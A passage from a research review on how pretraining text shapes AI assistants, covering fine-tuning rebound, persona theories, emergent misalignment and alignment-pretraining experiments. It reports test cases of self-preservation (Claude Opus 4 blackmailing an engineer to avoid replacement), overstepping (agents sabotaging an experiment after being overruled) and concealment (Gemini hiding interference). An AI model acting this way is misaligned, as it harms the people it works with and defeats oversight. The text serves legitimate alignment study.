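To test this, they searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the counting of a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Deletion adds nothing to a network, so most of what it needed to count a's must have been there already. They also trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, and it could still recover the number of a's. The probe alone wouldn't show that the network can still use this information, but the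 deletions do.

The old ability also came back quickly with retraining, especially when pretraining had included plenty of practice with b. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, a network with that practice needed only 100 to 1,000 steps to count a's well again, while one with little practice needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count b's in pretraining, and then had to learn a's, took 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The old ability therefore saved only about a third of the steps when the network had had little practice with b.

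The team repeated the experiment with small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories that included plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control whose pretraining data had no twists.

| Share of stories with a twist, by steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
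|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned twists, then trained to drop them | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories. The gap at 30 steps could then be nine stories against five. The training loss is firmer evidence. It fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

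These results bear on the competence reading. A model can stop showing an ability and pass every test for its absence, yet keep most of what it needs to use that ability. The internal directions that encode a persona can also persist. But the networks were small, and the result depended on the learning rate. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining rate, and the higher rate altered the old ability more under some conditions.

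### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a general reason for such revivals in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that pretrained models are hard to move away from their pretrained behaviour (resistance) and aligned models return towards it with further training (rebound).

The argument starts from the equivalence of prediction and compression. If a model gives a text probability p, an ideal code based on the model can store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor is a better compressor. A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly, and the best compromise favours the larger dataset. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller set of new data. Ji and colleagues prove that, as D₃ grows, the model's fit to the other two worsens at rates related by

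(rate for D₂) / (rate for D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|,

up to a constant factor, where |D| is the size of a dataset. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, alignment degrades roughly 1,000 times as fast. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets pooled together, but developers train in stages. In the last stage, gradient descent uses only D₃ and the current weights, not the number of examples that produced them. The size of the pretraining set could still matter by affecting the weights, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the texts, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The case for elasticity therefore rests mainly on the experiments.

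To test whether models resist fine-tuning, the researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on answers from the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were wide, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but one was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the results would look the same if earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

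To test for rebound, the team fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also faster in larger models (comparing 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (comparing checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

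Later work supports only part of this. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) ran similar reversals on newer models, including Llama 3.1. Rebound was again rapid, but its speed did not depend on how long the first training had lasted, which conflicts with the claim that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Models the team had trained to misbehave also rebounded, recovering after a few steps on harmless data.

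The variety of the safety data mattered more. Models trained on a fixed refusal template lost their safe behaviour faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the second round of training used general instructions unrelated to safety. Varied refusals cover more kinds of situation, so here broader coverage in fine-tuning also made the safe behaviour last longer.

Huang and colleagues also found an effect that a pull towards pretraining does not explain. They trained a behaviour into a model, trained it out until the model scored about the same as before, and then trained it in again. The model relearned the behaviour faster when the first round had been longer. This happened with safe answers, film reviews and misbehaviour. Fine-tuning can therefore leave its own hidden traces, and a company that starts from another company's fine-tuned model may inherit behaviour from both pretraining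 and fine-tuning.

The weakest part of the theory is the claim that a model holds more strongly to its pretrained state when it has been pretrained on more data. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so fine-tuning destroys more of its pretrained abilities. This is hard to reconcile with the claim. It also suggests another explanation for Ji and colleagues' result, because a more sensitive model would lose its alignment faster even if nothing pulled it back towards its pretrained state.

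Researchers have nonetheless kept building on elasticity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to individual training examples and finds that reversion comes disproportionately from examples where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the training target. Rapid rebound is well established, but it is still unclear why it happens and whether it grows with the amount of pretraining.

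### When inherited behaviour persists, fades or returns

The image experiments suggest that a behaviour is most likely to persist when the fine-tuning data don't bear on it or favour it, or when there are few fine-tuning examples. When the data do count against it, how much it fades depends on how long and how hard the developers train. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*.

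One study pretrained small language models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six ways, and then fine-tuned them on text that used only three of the six. The share of dropped forms in the models' output soon fell from half to almost zero. But when a dropped form appeared earlier in a sequence, the models still predicted what came next almost perfectly. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

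The difference comes from how the weights move. Adam, the standard training algorithm used here, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the steps keep going in the same direction, a weight covers a distance d in about d/η steps. If they go back and forth at random, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so covering d takes about (d/η)² steps. Luo and colleagues found that the dropped forms disappeared on the d/η timescale and the underlying ability faded on the (d/η)² timescale.

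In an invented example, steady movement at a learning rate of 0.0001 covers a distance of 0.01 in 100 steps, while random movement takes 10,000. At a tenth of that rate, they take 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate therefore lengthens the period in which a behaviour has gone from the output but the ability remains. This fits the finding that wrappers were clearest at low learning rates. The example differs from the linear model, in which random steps stay within the directions that the data test.

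Weight decay can make the ability fade sooner. A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the fading but did not affect the early change in output. Developers who use such a penalty to protect useful abilities may therefore protect unwanted ones too.

The same two stages appeared when the team pretrained a model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representation of French began to break down only after about 100. If the researchers reintroduced French before the breakdown, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much slower afterwards. In open coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages were separate only in some cases. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning, so they don't yet show how long suppressed abilities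 last in a commercial assistant.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally bring back a suppressed behaviour. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies unlearning, in which developers train a model to stop reproducing particular content. Fine-tuning on harmless data that did not include that content tended to restore it, whereas a model retrained without the content should have nothing to recover. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may therefore miss revived behaviour if it tests the model only before fine-tuning.

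## Why do AI assistants fall back on pretraining in unfamiliar situations?

Even without further fine-tuning, an assistant can show behaviour inherited from pretraining when it meets a kind of situation that its post-training left out. The fullest published account comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and starts with a test in which Claude blackmailed an engineer.

### The blackmail test

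In the test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. It had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic reported in 2025 that the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, the model made this threat in 84 per cent of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

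The testers had designed the scene to produce this behaviour, leaving the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic also saw no sign of the behaviour in more ordinary work, so the 84 per cent does not estimate how often the model would blackmail a real colleague.

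Earlier Claude models also chose blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, but Claude 4 was the first family that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. People had probably been using models with this tendency for some time before anyone examined it.

### A gap in safety training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's behaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training in useful skills. Or safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on its pretraining prior.

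They concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This had worked while people mostly used the models for chatting, but it gave little guidance to a model that could read an inbox and send messages. They thought the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it with what its pretraining made likely for an AI in such a story.

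In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scene had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though misbehaviour was still quite common when the AI was called Claude. If safety training had taught a general rule against sabotage, the name shouldn't have mattered. Apparently the training taught the model how Claude behaves, but did less to change what the model expected of other AIs.

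The researchers then tried to change the prior. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should think and act. None of the stories was written to resemble the tests. After fine-tuning on a general set of chats, the model misbehaved significantly less than one that had the same fine-tuning without the stories. Because the fine-tuning data were identical, the improvement must have come through the prior. This shows that story-like text can affect the behaviour, but not that science fiction caused it in the first place.

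The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues further trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, and alignment improved even in the version with no special preparation. They infer that reinforcement learning did not cause the problem. But they used tasks chosen to make models less harmful, so the experiment is a fair test of whether safety training had backfired but a poor test of whether training in other skills had caused the problem.

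### Training on look-alikes and training on advice

The obvious remedy was to train the model on scenarios like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not act unethically and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows average misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

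| Added training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Look-alike scenes where the AI declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Look-alike scenes where the AI declines and gives reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenes | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small gain from training on plain refusals is surprising, because every example showed the right choice in a very similar scene. To get better examples, the team added instructions while generating the answers, such as to respect established rules and leave final decisions to people, then deleted those instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice, whereas many of the earlier ones had just done some other task. An answer that explains why sabotage would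 be wrong is consistent with fewer rules than one that does another task, since a model might do another task only because it never noticed the opportunity for sabotage.

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only answers questions. In one example, the security architect of an electricity grid asks whether software should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. The AI discusses what went wrong in an earlier outage but doesn't pick a number, because the operators and their managers should decide that. Advice of this kind matched the largest look-alike set with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

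In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. When the team skipped that step, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no added training, so the subject matter alone did not produce the gain.

Training on look-alikes lowered the scores on the three tests but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit (not shown in the table), which covers a broader range of failures. The model trained on advice did best on that audit.

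A model could learn a narrow rule, such as never to use damaging secrets found in an email scene, or a broad one, such as never to coerce people to get its way. Training on similar scenes can't distinguish between these rules, just as driving on dry roads couldn't distinguish between policies that differed only on ice. The tests can't either, because they resemble the training data, but an audit can if it puts the model in a different kind of scene. The narrow rule doesn't apply to advice about copyright disputes and power grids, so a model has to learn something broader to reproduce that advice.

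Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released product, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on the test also makes the test less useful as a warning, because a low score then mostly describes behaviour in the tested situations and is weaker evidence about untested ones.

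### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues had more success when they combined the fiction with documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, podcast transcripts and other pretraining text. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning. At 350 million tokens, adding more documents was still lowering the rate. In experiments that started from a base model, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

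Many of those stories were about difficult conversations. They showed a character setting boundaries and staying calm, on the theory that the assistant would take on the same habits. The researchers don't know whether showing these habits was necessary, and say any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked as well. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The simplest change was to make the safety training more varied. Nearly all of the old exercises were chats containing a harmful request. The team kept the requests but varied the surrounding instructions and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task. Models trained on this mixture improved a little faster on the blackmail-type tests. So the presence of tools in a chat affected behaviour, even though it had seemed safe to ignore.

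Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on these tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out that a model would take harmful action in situations their tests miss. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. The researchers also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in newly written scenarios. In one scenario, a project's leader had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 then interfered with the experiment in 8 of 20 runs and told the team each time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and hid it in 11. Because the researchers had adjusted the scenario until it produced failures, often using these two models to do so, these rates don't indicate how often models interfere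 in ordinary use. But the failures show that good results on the older tests had left a good deal undiscovered.

### Characters learned from text

Why would a model fill the gap by acting as a blackmailer, when it could have stopped or produced nonsense? *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general answer. To predict text well, a network has to predict what people and characters will do, so during pretraining it learns to imitate many of them. Each such character, with its stable traits and values, is a persona. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character, much as a novel's readers encounter its characters rather than the novelist directly.

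The theory makes a prediction about fine-tuning. Given a prompt x and a training answer y, ask what sort of character would reply to x with y. Training on the pair should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues think somewhat too strong for the evidence, this is Bayes' rule again:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) P(y | x, c),

where c is a possible character for the Assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant starts out as a careful professional with probability 97 per cent, a careless beginner with 2 per cent and a saboteur with 1 per cent. Asked for ordinary code, they would put in a security hole 1, 30 and 60 per cent of the time. One training example with a hole reduces the professional's probability to 45 per cent. A second reduces it to 2 per cent, and the saboteur's is by then 65 per cent. The examples contain only code, but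 a saboteur also behaves badly on other subjects.

On this theory, a model in an unfamiliar situation can still continue the Assistant character. It has learned that the Assistant is an AI, and its pretraining text is full of AIs such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it's very hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that answer.

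Other evidence comes from behaviour that fits a human character better than a computer program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin's replies. When they told the model it was Pangolin, it replied in German.

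Most of these results were known before Marks and colleagues proposed the theory, so they show that the theory fits existing evidence but are weaker evidence that it predicts new results. Some evidence also suggests that models do not fully adopt the chosen character. Kutasov and colleagues found that, after the constitution training, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

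### Emergent misalignment

The most striking case for the theory is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they fine-tuned several models on answers containing insecure code, and the models then behaved in toxic ways on general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did.

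Fine-tuning on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational code still had security holes, so the holes alone can't explain the result. The persona selection model can explain it. A helpful professional would also write insecure code for a class on security, so the examples are no longer evidence of a saboteur. Developers now use the same idea in inoculation prompting, where they reword training prompts to make an unwanted answer acceptable, which limits how far the behaviour spreads.

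Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Several features for badly behaved characters were more active after the narrow fine-tuning. The most influential, which they named the toxic persona feature, also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, so it can arise without training on bad example answers.

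Villain personas explain only part of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active after the fine-tuning, and that restoring them realigned misaligned models. However, weakening many of these features in an aligned model caused little misbehaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the whole effect as an erosion of safety training, which would make it related to the rapid rebound that Ji and colleagues measured. This account is compatible with the villain one, because a model could lose some of what keeps it in the Assistant character and also become more inclined towards a worse character.

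In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the relevant features back to text. In four open models, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. When they strengthened single features in well-behaved models, up to 62 per cent of answers were misaligned. Adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text linked to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. These matches identify text that the features respond to. Testing whether models would behave better without that text requires controlled changes to the pretraining data.

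Fine-tuning a model on insecure code may damage its behaviour in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Insecure code contains no direct information about how to answer a question about politics or marriage, but the prior connects the two by associating kinds of behaviour with kinds of people. A developer who tests only the fine-tuned skill would miss the change.

### Persona directions in pretraining

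If post-training selects a character that already exists, traces of the character should be present in the base model. Researchers can look for them with persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits. To find one for evil, they prompt a model to write as an evil character and then as a harmless one, and average its internal activity over each set of texts. The difference between the averages is the vector:

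v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless).

Adding a multiple of v to the activity while the model writes should make the text more evil. This technique is called steering.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous traits in versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model saved at 17 points in its pretraining. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write well enough for the researchers to extract any, so the traits may have formed earlier. The evil vector reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

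Vectors from these early versions also steered the finished assistant, even after months more computation and several stages of post-training. Training on example answers mainly made impoliteness harder to bring out, and later training on preferences between answers did most to suppress evil and sycophancy, but neither stage erased the directions for these traits.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed, but their measurements support a more modest claim. The earliest vectors scored only about 0.3 for similarity to those from the end of pretraining, where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones about 0, so most of the detail came later. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Steering also forces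 a trait on a model by changing its internal activations. It therefore shows that the model can still produce evil text, which bears on the competence reading, but not how often an ordinary prompt would lead it to do so.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the internal activity for each. In all three models, the roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the model's normal assistant. Evaluators and consultants were among the most similar to it, and bards, hermits and ghosts among the least. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the direction from the average role to the normal assistant.

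They then steered base models along the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. So before post-training the direction represented helpful humans, and its association with being an AI seems to have come later.

The finished models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when simulated users talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Drift made harmful answers more likely, but not certain. In one model, distance from the Assistant end after a role-playing turn correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn. Angels and demons were about equally far from that end, but demons gave more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues kept the activity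 from drifting beyond a set limit, harmful answers to role-playing attacks fell by nearly 60 per cent with no loss on tests of ability. They describe post-training as only loosely tethering a model to its region.

An assistant may fall back on other characters even in situations that its post-training covered, if that training was too weak. Drift in emotional conversations may be an example. These conversations are a common use of chatbots, and it would be odd if developers had left them out of post-training altogether, so gaps in coverage alone don't easily explain the drift.

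### Traits from stories about people

The persona selection model implies that training examples change the Assistant when they are evidence about the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories about other people can change it too. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write 6,000 short stories in which one human asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking turns rude and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice. The researchers tested the model in ordinary chats on new topics. It never gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite, but it did in 16 per cent of conversations when the user turned rude, compared with under 1 per cent for a model trained only on the harmless stories.

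An ordinary test with polite users would have missed this, and so would a check of the training data that looked only for bad behaviour by AIs.

Even unspoken attitudes carried over to the model, Kimi-K2.6. In another experiment, the characters gave good help with spreadsheets while their body language suggested either pleasure or distaste. The researchers later offered the model a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66 per cent of the time if the characters had seemed to enjoy spreadsheets and 16 per cent if they had seemed to dislike them. Before fine-tuning, it chose the spreadsheet 36 per cent of the time.

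The Assistant copied characters more often when they resembled it. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the model picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of tests and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. It also copied characters with mugs and sweatshirts from elite universities more than twice as often as characters from other universities. Nobody had deliberately taught the Assistant that it resembled graduates of elite universities such as Yale, and no one would guess this from talking to the model.

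These results don't fit easily with the persona selection model in its plain form. Writing about a poisoner doesn't make a novelist a poisoner, so a story the Assistant writes on request should reveal little about the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* proposes a simpler mechanism, in which a network's internal state when someone insults a helpful character may be close to its state when a user insults the Assistant, so the network continues the chat the way the stories continued. This still requires the Assistant to share its internal representation with human characters, which is the part of the persona selection model that matters most for inherited behaviour.

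The experiments also complicate Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail. In preliminary trials, stories about AIs did not affect the Assistant significantly more than stories about humans did. If that holds up, Claude's behaviour may have come partly from stories about cornered humans as well as fictional computers. It is unclear how much such stories affect the Assistant in real pretraining, where they make up a small part of the data. Simple habits survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chats, but the effect was much weaker in a base model trained on a mixture closer to real pretraining text.

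### Could something other than the persona be in charge?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona accounts for, and they describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. It plays the character while this is useful and could drop it in an extreme situation. At the other extreme, the network is more like an operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the simulated characters. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run, and that choice could serve some purpose learned in training.

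The argument for the operating-system view is that post-training mostly rewards what a helpful, knowledgeable person would say, and the network can already imitate such people. Adapting an existing character is easier than building a new source of goals. But goal-directed behaviour does not need a persona. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning from random weights, with no human games to imitate.

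Researchers tested whether the Assistant's preferences also affect text the model writes in the user's voice. They wrote a user message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 an easy probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped, while the base model was typically close to even.

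Post-training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's own speech. On the shoggoth view, the network itself now has preferences, while on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to other text. The network may also have come to expect stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles the matter.

The middle view has the most worrying consequence for testing. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it might switch, for that one subject, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The user gets a false impression either way, but in the second case no character is lying, so a search for a dishonest persona would find nothing.

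How completely the persona account describes future models may depend on how developers train them. Marks and colleagues did not find that it became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. But they expect that much more post-training would give networks more chance to learn goals that don't come from any character.

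## Does changing the pretraining data change the final system?

The most direct way to test whether pretraining text shapes an assistant is to change the text, keep all later training the same, and compare the finished models. Such experiments are rare because each version needs its own training run. The few that exist show an effect that is large on questions closely related to the added text, much weaker on less related questions, and sensitive to later training.

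### Models that differ only in what they learned about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models for about $35,000 each. The baseline model learned from 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For a second version, the team removed most discussion of AI, using a list of key terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the documents. Two more versions kept the ordinary text and added invented articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved well in the documents added for one version and badly in those added for the other. Each set made up about 1 per cent of the tokens.

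The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, would help an AI pursue almost any goal. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the designer's own values while hiding this from evaluators. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team left the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, out of the documents to see whether any effect would spread to situations they didn't cover.

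All the models then went through the same post-training, on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action on the questions with matching documents. The figures after post-training were measured with a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
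|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added only at the end | 1% | 9% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AIs added only at the end | 74% | 43% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. It also helped on held-out questions, where misalignment in the base model fell from 40 to 6 per cent, so the models had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. But the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, so this shows fairly limited generalisation.

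Post-training narrowed the gap between the baseline and the model with good examples from 36 points to about 25. The prior still had a large effect, probably because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and not AIs that deceive their developers or seek power. The questions therefore largely tested behaviour that post-training didn't cover, where a prior should matter most.

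Better post-training might have closed the gap without any change to the prior. OLMo 2, an open model of similar size that was not part of the experiment, chose the misaligned action 8 per cent of the time with the same prompt. Its pretraining also differed, so this is only weak evidence.

When text about badly behaved AIs appeared throughout pretraining, the model looked slightly worse than the baseline before post-training and clearly better afterwards. When the text appeared only at the end of pretraining, the model was worse at both stages. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may give a model a clearer internal representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can then target, but they have not tested this explanation. A developer who tested only the base models would have ranked the baseline above the model exposed throughout pretraining, the reverse of their order after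 post-training.

The team also checked whether harmless fine-tuning would undo the post-training, as the elasticity theory predicts. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Misalignment stayed roughly where post-training had left it. The model with good examples could not have shown much of a return to its base-model level, since it scored 9 per cent before and after post-training. But post-training had lowered the baseline's score by 11 points, and that improvement largely remained.

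However, a good prior did not protect against emergent misalignment. When the team fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. The added documents had changed what the model did by default, but not how it responded to new evidence that the assistant gives bad advice.

There is also some doubt about what in the documents helped. Classic novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion, helped much less than documents about the tested situations. Anthropic had more success with stories, but it used different tests and much more capable models. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their large effect may come mainly from how closely the documents matched the questions.

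### A replication with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage between the main pretraining run and post-training. The researchers trained one copy of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about badly behaved AIs, and gave a third copy neither set.

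The researchers then trained all three copies to reason, using example answers and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems. They left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had, which left less room for improvement.

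Seven tests of chat behaviour gave less consistent results. They covered deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, blackmail and other problems. On five of them, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the model trained on documents about bad AIs performed similarly. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model with no added documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

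The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on tests where they acted as agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. The model trained on documents about good AIs did best at two of these tasks, involving collusion and falsified logs, and worst at another. Further reinforcement learning improved all three models' behaviour on most of the chat tests, and it had a larger effect than the documents did on the tests least like the documents.

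### Why the two studies differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. On the one test they share, both found that the documents had an effect in the expected direction. Tice and colleagues did not run agent tests because their models were too weak. Their results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding that the effect fades on more distant tests, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

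It doesn't explain why the effect was smaller on the shared questions. OpenAI added its documents late and used only 340 million tokens, compared with about 5.5 billion in the main version of the original experiment. But Tice and colleagues also tried adding only 500 million tokens at the very end, and this worked about as well after post-training. So late timing and a small quantity are not enough to explain the difference, unless larger models need more text. OpenAI says it may have used too few tokens.

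Post-training is a more likely cause. Tice and colleagues post-trained on example conversations and preferences, without reinforcement learning on problems that have checkable answers. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning in an invented world. A model assigned crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fair-allocation rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. A model midtrained on documents about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control when both were then fine-tuned on examples. When both were instead trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 points.

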